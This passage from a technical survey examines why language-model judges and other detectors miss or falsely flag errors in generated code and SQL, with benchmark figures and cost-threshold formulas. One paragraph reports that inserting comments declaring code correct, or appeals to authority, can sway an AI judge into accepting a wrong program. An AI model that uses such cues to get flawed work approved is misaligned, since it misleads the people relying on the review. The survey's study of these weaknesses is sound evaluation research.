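Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write new tests that would pass with the developers' patch and fail with the generated one, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference in behaviour is not always an error, since a task can have more than one acceptable solution, so they checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' reported success rates by just over six percentage points.

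In one task, SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting switched off. CodeStory's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates in that case. The developers' patch corrected the check instead. Only a test that used an imaginary coordinate with the setting off could distinguish the two patches.

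These tests still catch a far larger share of errors than the rules in text-to-SQL do. The study's figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed. If 11% of those were wrong and every rejected patch was wrong, the tests' recall would be roughly 87%. But the developers wrote these tests after they had a working solution. Someone who asks a model to write new code will often have fewer tests, or none.

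### Tests that fail correct code

The calculation above assumes that every rejected patch was wrong, but tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

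In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not ask for. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug in a SymPy function, but its tests came from an update that fixed three bugs.

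OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and there may be more among the tasks it did not cover. But tests, like other detectors, lose precision as generators improve, because faulty tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision named it in 4.1%.

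## Why do language models approve wrong code?

Researchers have proposed five main causes. The model judging the code may lack the knowledge to recognize an error, see too little context, misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the code, favour its own output, or be overconfident. The evidence is strongest for missing knowledge. Several experiments also show that models approve their own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, but they do not cleanly distinguish a model favouring its own output from a model making the same mistake twice. Evidence on missing context is mixed. Overconfidence is easy to measure, but measuring it does not explain why the model is so confident.

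### Missing knowledge

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight models recognize invented features in code. The benchmark contains 1,951 pairs of short completions in seven programming languages. Each pair fills the same gap in a real file from GitHub, once correctly and once with a hallucination, which here means something plausible that does not exist. For example, `df.remove_nulls()` looks like a command in pandas, a Python library for tables of data, but does not exist.

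Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the wrong versions by changing one element at a time: an imported package, a method (a function attached to an object), a parameter (a named option of a function) or a variable. To confirm the labels, the researchers ran both versions of each file. The correct version had to run without an error, and the wrong version had to produce the error expected for its type. Three experts then reviewed the pairs, removed six and edited 207.

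Each judge saw one completion at a time with the surrounding code, reasoned about it and marked it correct or wrong. The last four columns of the table show how often the judge was right about both versions in a pair.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Imports | Methods | Parameters | Undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98.1% | 93.8% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
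| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.7% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 98.6% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8% | 86.5% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.9% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 78.2% | 66.3% | 83.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.4% | 83.6% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 74.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 73.0% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 58.0% |

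All eight judges had higher precision than recall, but the gaps were only 4 to 12 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Opus missed about 121 of the 1,951 wrong completions and flagged about 35 correct ones. GPT-5.4 missed about 263 wrong completions and flagged about 74 correct ones.

Undefined variables were the easiest type for every judge, and imports were the hardest on average. Judges got both versions right in 86% of pairs with undefined variables, compared with 68% of import pairs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini did worst on parameters, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did worst on methods, although Erfanian and colleagues write that imports were hardest for every judge.

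This difference helps separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of reasoning. A judge can find an undefined variable by tracing the names in the file. To recognize a fake import, it needs knowledge of which packages exist, which it can't work out from the file. A gap in knowledge can also make a judge fail an import pair by rejecting a real package it doesn't recognize.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference outside programming. The study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much the error rate would fall if users kept only the answers that a judge accepted. The reduction was larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for general knowledge and science. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, but checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as supplying it.

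### How far the Delulu scores apply

The pairs in Delulu are harder than a random sample of such mistakes because Erfanian and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of four judges accepted the wrong version or at least two rejected the correct one. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of these four judges and one of the eight in the final test, so the selection may have put it at a disadvantage.

The selection probably doesn't explain why imports were hard, because all four judges already did worst on imports before the selection. At that stage, though, nobody had confirmed the labels by running the code.

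By design, half of the completions are wrong, which raises precision. If only 18% were wrong, as with the leading text-to-SQL system of August 2026, precision would be 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 83% for GPT-5.4 and 43% for GPT-4o-mini at the same recall and false-alarm rates.

The benchmark also leaves out logic errors. Every wrong completion in it fails when run, so executing the code would find all of them. In text-to-SQL, by contrast, most wrong queries run without an error. The 93.8% recall therefore measures how well Claude 4.5 Opus recognizes invented names. Its recall could be much lower for code that runs but does the wrong thing.

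### Missing context and unclear requests

A judge may approve wrong code because it cannot see something it needs, such as another part of the project. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025) looked for this problem in the verdicts of eight models, which are now several generations old. The models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions, most of which they had written themselves. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python functions.

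The researchers examined 15 wrong approvals from each judge by hand. In 37% of cases, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the request explicitly asked for. In 32%, it lacked context, for instance because a correct solution needed an object defined elsewhere. In 27%, the request was ambiguous.

Crupi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 138 programming tasks that needed only the language's standard library. If missing context were a major cause, the judges should have done better on these tasks, but the results were much the same. This is stronger evidence than the hand classification, which relied on people's views of what had gone wrong, but the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways.

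Context clearly did help in the study of solar-cell questions described earlier, where Claude Opus caught more errors when it could also see the SQL queries and their results. This is compatible with Crupi and colleagues' finding because their judges always had the code, whereas the solar-cell judge initially couldn't see how the system had reached its answer.

### Bugs that are hard to see

Overlooked bugs were the most common cause of wrong approvals in the hand classification, but the same models easily found some bugs. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both approved and planted one small bug in each. Both models then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions.

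Part of this success came about because GPT-4-turbo reacted to any change in the code. When the researchers rewrote the functions without changing their behavior, it rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python versions. Even so, it did much better on planted bugs than on wrong Java functions written by models, half of which it accepted. A planted bug breaks code that otherwise does what the user asked, whereas a model's own mistake can be a consistent solution to a slightly different problem, so nothing in the code looks out of place.

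Code that is almost correct is especially difficult for models to judge. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. The best model succeeded 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, but 66.8% of the time when they passed 70% to 90% of them. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

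Using stronger models to write the programs made much less difference. When the wrong programs still failed at least half of their tests, the best model's success rate was 83.7%. As generators improve, their mistakes may therefore become harder to detect mainly because more of their wrong programs are nearly right.

Judges can also respond to features that don't affect whether the code works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested six such features, including comments that declare the code correct, appeals to authority and changes to variable names. In one example, a judge rejected a wrong program, then accepted it after the researchers added an appeal to authority.

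### Repeating the generator's mistake

Gong and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous question. A user asks for total sales last quarter, and the database has one column for gross sales and another for net sales. Suppose the user wants net sales but the generator chooses gross. If the same model then checks the query, it may interpret the question the same way and approve the query. This can happen even if the model doesn't favour its own work, and a different model with the same reading would make the same mistake.

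*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the earliest evidence, though none of its three tasks involved code. Experts labelled 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and twelve models then looked for errors. Stronger models tended to have higher precision but lower recall. GPT-4 caught fewer than 12% of the errors in its own responses to two of the tasks. Human experts caught 82% to 95% of the errors in GPT-4's responses.

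In Delulu, stronger judges generally had both higher precision and higher recall, so it does not show the same trade-off. However, its judges were looking for a very different kind of error.

The 2024 results also allow a comparison between a model's own errors and another model's. The table shows recall for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Claude wrote none of the responses, so its scores help show whether Llama 2's errors were simply easier to find.

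| Task | GPT-4 on GPT-4's errors | GPT-4 on Llama 2's errors | Claude on GPT-4's errors | Claude on Llama 2's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 48.0% | 81.2% | 35.9% | 72.7% |
| Checking claims against a text | 6.8% | 25.8% | 38.6% | 32.6% |
| Deciding if a question is answerable | 11.5% | 45.2% | 26.4% | 13.3% |

On the maths task, both judges detected Llama 2's errors much more easily than GPT-4's, so the results don't suggest that a model has particular trouble with its own mistakes. On the other two tasks, GPT-4's recall was about four times as high for Llama 2's errors as for its own, while Claude's recall was lower for Llama 2's errors than for GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have had particular trouble with its own mistakes on these two tasks, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of responses contained different mixes of errors.

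Lu and colleagues measured the effect more directly and found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models than from unrelated ones. Even between unrelated models, a judge was somewhat more likely to accept the other's mistakes when their solutions were more similar. We would expect this if models with similar training make similar mistakes, but the finding is a correlation, and the study included no coding tasks.

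Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This may be because strong reasoning models already check their work before they answer. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 had often already missed the mistakes in its answers once, so a second check by the same model may catch few of them.

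*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar effect for questions about medical images. All six judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The judges were not told which model had written each answer, and the comparison adjusted for differences between judges, generators and questions.

### Do models favour their own code?

Gong and colleagues attribute the low recall of self-checking to self-preference bias, a tendency of models to favour their own output. They cite earlier research for this explanation but do not test it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and judged all the queries in their experiments, so they have no other generator or judge to compare it with.

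Their results also suggest that self-preference is not the whole explanation. With the yes/no question, recall was far higher for DIN-SQL's queries than for MAC-SQL's, even though the same model wrote both sets. DIN-SQL's errors were probably easier to spot, because many more of them produced an abnormal result, such as an empty one.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests this bias directly on code. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems. Each model then judged whether its own and the others' solutions would pass particular tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check. For each failed test, they recorded whether the judge had predicted a pass.

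The main score is how often a judge passed its own failing code, divided by how often it passed failing code from unrelated models. A score of 1 means it passed both at the same rate.

| Judge | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 16.57–24.58 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 4.91–7.18 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.21 | 2.03–2.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.58–1.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.30–1.38 |
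| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.97–1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.62–1.07 |

Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-5's ratio was strikingly high, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because it rarely passed other models' failing code, even a modest rate of mistakes on its own code would produce a high ratio.

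A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to find. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how accurately all twelve models had judged them. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group, where its own code no longer had a clear advantage. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

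Crupi and colleagues found little sign of self-preference in the older models they tested. GPT-4-turbo was the only judge that rated its own code significantly more generously than other models' code, and the effect size was negligible. But their statistical test combined verdicts on correct and wrong code, so it could have missed a difference that appeared only on wrong code.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) used a stricter control to re-examine studies in which a judge chose between two answers, one of them its own. It took the cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choices were probably due to difficulty with the question rather than a preference for its own answers.

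The control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across nine datasets, one of which contained coding tasks. With the control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In one reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers.

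This finding weakens many earlier claims of self-preference, but it doesn't directly contradict Pombal and colleagues. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models on comparing two answers, whereas GPT-5 judged one program at a time. It would be useful to apply their control to GPT-5 next, because it compares wrong answers to the same question, not just to questions of similar difficulty.

Even that control could not fully separate favouritism from a shared misreading. If GPT-5 misreads a problem in an unusual way, it may approve its own wrong solution because it misreads the problem again when judging, but still detect a different mistake in another model's solution. Either way, a model is often poor at detecting its own errors.

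### Overconfidence

Gong and colleagues' confidence scores show that a model can partly distinguish correct queries from wrong ones and still miss most errors. For DIN-SQL's queries, a random correct query had a 73% chance of scoring higher than a random wrong one (this chance is the area under the curve, or AUC). Yet flagging every query with a score of 0.5 or lower caught only 18% of the errors.

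The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall depends on how many wrong queries fall below the cut-off. Suppose a model gave every correct query a score of 0.9 and every wrong query 0.8. The AUC would be 100%, but a cut-off of 0.5 would catch none of the wrong queries, while one of 0.85 would catch them all without a false alarm.

Claude's scores were too high in a similar way. Going by the published figures, it gave about 88% of DIN-SQL's queries a score above 0.5, although only about 40% were correct. When the researchers asked the same model for a yes/no verdict on the same queries, it caught 43% of the errors, so it had some of the information needed to catch more errors.

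A better cut-off would catch more errors but also flag more correct queries, because at an AUC of 73% the scores of correct and wrong queries overlap a lot. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 63% of the errors would also flag about 30% of the correct queries.

For the other three text-to-SQL systems, the AUC was only about 64%, and the same cut-off caught even fewer errors. The judge's scores for these systems were too high and did not reliably rank correct queries above wrong ones. Moving the cut-off would raise recall, but the judge would still lack the necessary knowledge or misread the question.

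## Why do designers accept lower recall?

Someone has to check every flag, and people who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to the detector. Designers can usually find more errors by letting the detector flag code on weaker evidence, but precision then tends to fall. The right balance depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, and on how common errors are.

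### Ways to flag more or less

Designers can trade recall for precision by changing the threshold of a detector that outputs a probability, or the instructions of a detector that is a language model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, tested instructions for a code reviewer that ranged from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz calls the number of issues to report the "most basic knob". Asking GPT-5 for every possible issue gives high recall and low precision, while asking only for serious bugs gives high precision and low recall.

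Limiting the number of comments has a similar effect. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, cutting the limit from five comments to three reduced Claude Opus 5's recall from 72% to 63%, and raising it to ten increased recall to 77%. Even the ten-comment setting was fairly cautious, because under the standard prompt the model was instructed to report only important findings.

### When is a flag worth raising?

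Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a flag as:

(probability correct × cost saved) − cost of human checking − (probability incorrect × cost of a false alarm)

A correct flag prevents harm, but someone has to check every flag, whether it is right or wrong. A false alarm can do further damage, for example by prompting a needless change. *ConceptRM* (2026) points out that language models often write wrong review comments in an authoritative tone. Junior developers may accept these comments, while senior developers spend time disproving them.

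The expression gives the lowest probability at which a flag is worth raising. Let p be the probability that the flag is correct, S the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. The flag is worth raising if:

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Collecting the terms with p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so:

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose checking a flag costs $20, a false alarm costs another $40, and catching a real error saves an amount S. Flagging a piece of code is then worthwhile only if the probability that it contains an error is above $60 ÷ (S + $40).

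| Problem | Cost saved by a correct flag | Lowest probability worth flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a comment | $15 | Never worth flagging |
| Duplicated code | $80 | 50% |
| Ordinary bug | $560 | 10% |
| Security hole | $60,000 | 0.1% |

The typo isn't worth flagging even if the detector is certain, because checking the flag costs more than the typo does.

The threshold is the minimum probability of error for a flag. A detector that flags ordinary bugs at 10% or above will have a precision higher than 10%, because some flags will be above the minimum. The calculation also needs accurate probabilities. If a judge is overconfident that code is correct, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was with DIN-SQL's queries, it will leave errors unflagged even when their actual probability is above the threshold.

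The harm from false alarms is the hardest to estimate, because they also make developers less likely to act on later flags. Once developers ignore a detector, even its correct flags don't help. This gives designers a reason to set the threshold higher than the immediate harm from any single false alarm would suggest.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust". Trębacz and colleagues argue that a slow or noisy safeguard will protect nobody, however many bugs it could find, because people will bypass it.

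Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Of these comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer misses, because a missed bug produces no comment for the developer to act on or rate. The figures are also only a rough guide to precision, because developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Trębacz describes dismissing comments at first, then finding after an hour of investigation that they were right.

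OpenAI noticed that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which would be evidence of fewer misses, but its post gives no number. OpenAI also warns that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

OpenAI reverses these priorities for the automated checks it uses to train its code-writing models. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. No developer has to read the flags, so false alarms waste little checking time and don't erode trust. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. However, a model trained to satisfy oversensitive checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code.

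### Meta's Code Quality Score

Meta chose a much more extreme setting for a tool that looks for problems such as duplicated logic and hard-to-read code. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One Llama model lists possible issues, and another scores each from 0 to 10. The system discards low-scoring issues, then applies hand-written filters to the rest.

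The table compares the full system with two alternatives. The counts are estimates based on the roughly 192 known issues that the published scores imply.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | Correct comments | Wrong comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama model alone | 13.48% | 9.25% | 18 | 113 |
| Full system | 78.20% | 1.20% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, with filters | 51.63% | 11.45% | 22 | 21 |

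The second model and the filters removed almost all the wrong comments, but also about 15 of the 18 correct ones. The full system seems to have made only about three comments on the test set, so its 78% precision is very uncertain.

The list of known issues came from reviews by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which engineers then checked. The comparison therefore favours Claude, and a valid comment about an issue that all three models missed would count as wrong.

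Wong and colleagues say that developers want the reported issues to be valid and don't mind if the system misses others. This makes sense for problems that cost little, which are worth flagging only when the detector has high confidence in them. Using Claude in both roles would add about 40 comments, roughly half of them correct. With the invented costs above, these comments would be worth making only if each issue cost more than about $80.

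Meta has made the system available to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60% of their votes on its comments are positive. Like OpenAI's figures, these votes cover only comments the engineers saw.

### When errors are rare

Designers also accept lower recall because even a small false-alarm rate can greatly reduce precision when most code is correct. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best judge on the Delulu benchmark of invented code features, had a recall of 93.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. The table applies those rates to 10,000 completions.

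| Share of completions that are wrong | Wrong completions flagged | Correct completions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,690 | 90 | 98% |
| 10% | 938 | 162 | 85% |
| 2% | 188 | 176 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 47 | 179 | 21% |

The first row uses the benchmark's own mix of correct and wrong completions. The 2% row is probably more realistic for this type of mistake. When Erfanian and colleagues had eleven open models fill the same gaps, 0.7% to 2.0% of the completions were closer to the invented version than to the correct one. The models also made other mistakes, and even the best one failed on 15.5% of the gaps.

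To reach 90% precision at the same recall when 2% of completions are wrong, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, roughly one-ninth of its actual rate. If the designer can lower the rate that far only by requiring stronger evidence for each flag, recall will fall.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found the same problem with much better judges than those in Jin and Chen's study. Farrag repeated that study with six newer models and found that many of its labels were wrong. For example, the tests for the MBPP tasks never ran their checks, and some programs labeled correct had bugs.

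With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. Jin and Chen's models had averaged 41.9% and 60.7%. The corrected labels explain only part of the difference, since the newer models rejected 14.9% and 20.3% under the original scoring.

The newer models also missed only about 1% of the buggy programs. But with the longer prompt, about 35% of their flags would be false alarms if one program in ten had a bug, and about 12% if three in ten did.

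### A stricter prompt for parallel programs

*Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues, 2026) shows especially clearly the effect of asking a model to be more cautious. MPI is a standard way for the parts of a parallel program, running on many processors, to exchange messages. Typical errors include two processes waiting for each other forever and a process changing data that another operation is still using.

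Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each of about 2,000 short MPI programs had an error. With the first prompt, it caught nearly every bug but also flagged more than half of the correct programs. The researchers then rewrote the prompt, telling the model to assume the code was correct unless it found irrefutable evidence of an error.

| Prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 10% of programs had bugs |
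|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.7% | 54.8% | 88.2% | 17% |
| Rewritten | 75.1% | 4.8% | 98.5% | 63% |

The first prompt's precision looks good only because about 81% of the programs in the benchmark have bugs. For the same reason, the rewritten prompt lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 79.0%. If only 10% of the programs had bugs, the same change would raise accuracy from about 50% to 93%.

In a set of 1,000 programs with 100 bugs, the rewritten prompt would miss about 23 more bugs than the first but raise 450 fewer false alarms. With the invented costs used earlier, the first prompt would be better only if each missed bug cost more than about $1,200.

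Caution reduced recall less when the model looked for one specific type of error. For invalid parameters, such as a negative process number, a rewritten prompt cut the false-alarm rate from 18.1% to 4.3%, while recall fell only from 93.6% to 87.0%.

### Losses along a chain of checks

Auville and colleagues also built a chain of three stages, all using Claude. In the first, a "manager" lists the types of error a program might have. "Specialists" then confirm or reject each suspected error, and a "judge" settles unclear cases. The later stages can't catch a bug the manager misses, because the relevant specialist never sees it. The researchers therefore set a low threshold for the manager to list an error and a high one for the specialists to confirm it.

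The benchmark has 63 programs with a local concurrency error, in which a process uses memory that an unfinished operation still needs. The manager suspected the right type of error in 45 of them, the specialist confirmed 33, and 25 remained at the end. Recall for the whole chain is the product of the shares that each stage keeps:

45/63 × 33/45 × 25/33 = 25/63, or 39.7%

Each stage kept more than 70% of the cases it received, but the chain as a whole lost about 60% of the cases it started with. Three stages that each kept 90% would have a combined recall of 73%.

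These figures count a bug as found only if the chain identified the right type of error. The chain flagged 87.6% of all bugs in the benchmark, some as the wrong type, but also about 40% of the correct programs. Using the first single prompt on a random 70% of programs and the second on the rest would catch about 91% of bugs at almost the same false-alarm rate. The chain was therefore useful for identifying the type of error, but not for detecting whether a program had one.

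Designers chain stages together because each stage removes more false alarms. If each of three stages kept 90% of the correct flags but only 30% of the wrong ones, the chain would keep 73% of the correct flags and 2.7% of the wrong ones. The gain is smaller if the stages share blind spots, because a later stage may let through the same false alarms as an earlier one.

### When repair breaks correct code

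Some systems send flagged code straight to a language model for repair. A false alarm can then turn a correct query into a wrong one, which Hong and colleagues call corruption. They found that a model asked to correct a query tends to change it even if nothing is wrong. The net gain from repair is:

(wrong queries flagged × share fixed) − (correct queries flagged × share broken)

The table shows the results for three methods on GPT-4o's 1,534 BIRD queries. The published accuracy gains imply the numbers of broken queries.

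| Method | Wrong queries flagged | Fixed | Correct queries flagged | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair after execution failure | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Self-correction | 205 | 162 | 126 | 126 | 36 |
| ErrorLLM | 516 | 278 | 128 | 119 | 159 |

Self-correction found ten times as many errors as the execution check and fixed 79% of them, but its net gain was less than twice that of the execution check. It seems to have broken essentially every correct query it flagged.

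Like flagging, repair helps only above a certain precision. If a method fixes 79% of the wrong queries it flags and breaks all the correct ones it flags, its precision must be above 100 ÷ (79 + 100), or 56%, for it to fix more queries than it breaks. Self-correction's precision was 62%, only six percentage points above that threshold.

With a better generator, repair can lower accuracy instead of raising it. Hong and colleagues also tested repair on queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a system with an accuracy of 71.38%. If self-correction had distinguished wrong queries from correct ones as well as before, its precision would have been only about 45%, well below the break-even point. In the test, self-correction reduced accuracy to 61.28% and SQLFixAgent reduced it to 68.77%, while ErrorLLM raised it slightly, to 72.29%.

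Newer models seem to do less damage, at least to short functions. In Farrag's study, 35 of 121 fixes to correct programs, or 29%, failed the tests or did not run. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed. At these rates, repair would fix as many programs as it broke at a precision of only about 24%. But some tasks had just three tests, so the tests may have missed a few harmful changes.

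### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

For security holes and other serious errors, the threshold can be so low that almost any suspicion is worth checking. Some organizations send all code to a human reviewer, whether or not a detector has flagged it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites the guidelines of OWASP, a software security organization, and Debian, which develops a version of Linux. Both require human review of every pull request, partly because of security concerns.

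People can review all the code and still miss errors. Developers at a large software company told Newman and colleagues that AI tools had increased the number and size of pull requests, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Extra false alarms would take up more of reviewers' limited attention.

A company may also set a minimum recall. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as filters for warnings from static analysis tools. The best method classified 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so some manual review was still necessary. Such a filter also cannot find bugs that the static analysis tool never flagged.

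Trębacz argues that different parts of a codebase need different levels of scrutiny depending on their risk. OpenAI's reviewer accepts separate instructions for each project or package, so a team could ask it to report every suspected bug in its payment system but only serious bugs in an experimental notebook.

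## How many errors remain after the detector has run?

The number of errors that remain depends on how many outputs were wrong and what share of those the detector flags. On GPT-4o's BIRD queries, a detector with 100% precision left 657 of 677 errors unflagged, while one with 80% precision left 161.

### Two formulas

Suppose a generator writes N outputs and a share p of them are wrong. A detector flags a share r of the wrong outputs (its recall) and a share f of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). There are N × p wrong outputs, and the detector leaves a share 1 − r of them unflagged:

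misses = N × p × (1 − r)

This formula does not include precision. Two detectors with equal recall on the same outputs miss the same number of errors, even if 90% of one detector's flags are correct and only 50% of the other's are.

The detector also leaves N × (1 − p) × (1 − f) correct outputs unflagged. The residual error rate is the misses divided by all unflagged outputs, and N cancels out:

residual error rate = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

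The same result is simpler in odds:

odds after checking = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) ÷ (1 − f)]

If a detector has a recall of 30% and no false alarms, the odds that an unflagged output is wrong are 0.7 times the odds before detection. False alarms raise the error rate among unflagged outputs because they remove correct outputs from that group. A detector that flags at random flags the same share of correct and incorrect outputs, so the odds stay the same.

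### What remains of the BIRD errors

The table applies the formulas to GPT-4o's queries in Hong and colleagues' comparison of six detectors. It shows what a user would receive if the system withheld every flagged query.

| Detector | Queries delivered | Wrong queries among them | Residual error rate | Correct queries withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,534 | 677 | 44.1% | 0 |
| Execution failure | 1,514 | 657 | 43.4% | 0 |
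| Fixed rules | 1,490 | 633 | 42.5% | 0 |
| Self-detection | 1,121 | 480 | 42.8% | 216 |
| Self-correction | 1,203 | 472 | 39.2% | 126 |
| SQLFixAgent | 911 | 199 | 21.8% | 145 |
| ErrorLLM | 890 | 161 | 18.1% | 128 |

The two detectors with perfect precision barely change the error rate. Self-detection withholds 413 queries but still leaves a slightly higher error rate than the fixed rules, which withhold 44. ErrorLLM cuts the error rate by more than half, but it leaves 644 questions unanswered, including 128 that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

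Even with ErrorLLM, almost one in five of the queries that pass the detector is wrong. A detector with the same 14.9% false-alarm rate would need a recall of about 94% to reduce that share to 5%. If the generator got only 18% of queries wrong, a recall of about 80% would be enough.

### Withholding, repairing or asking a person

Withholding is only one way to handle a flagged query. If the system repairs it instead, the user gets an answer to every question, but two more kinds of error remain:

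wrong queries after repair = misses + flagged errors not fixed + correct queries broken

For ErrorLLM, this is 161 + 238 + 119 = 518. A person who reviewed every flagged query without mistakes would leave only the 161 missed errors and restore the 128 correct queries that the detector had flagged. The next table compares the three options, using repair figures derived from each method's published accuracy.

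| Detector | Wrong if withheld | Wrong if repaired | Wrong after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | 657 of 1,514 (43.4%) | 658 of 1,534 (42.9%) | 657 of 1,534 (42.8%) |
| Self-correction | 472 of 1,203 (39.2%) | 641 of 1,534 (41.8%) | 472 of 1,534 (30.8%) |
| SQLFixAgent | 199 of 911 (21.8%) | 633 of 1,534 (41.3%) | 199 of 1,534 (13.0%) |
| ErrorLLM | 161 of 890 (18.1%) | 518 of 1,534 (33.8%) | 161 of 1,534 (10.5%) |

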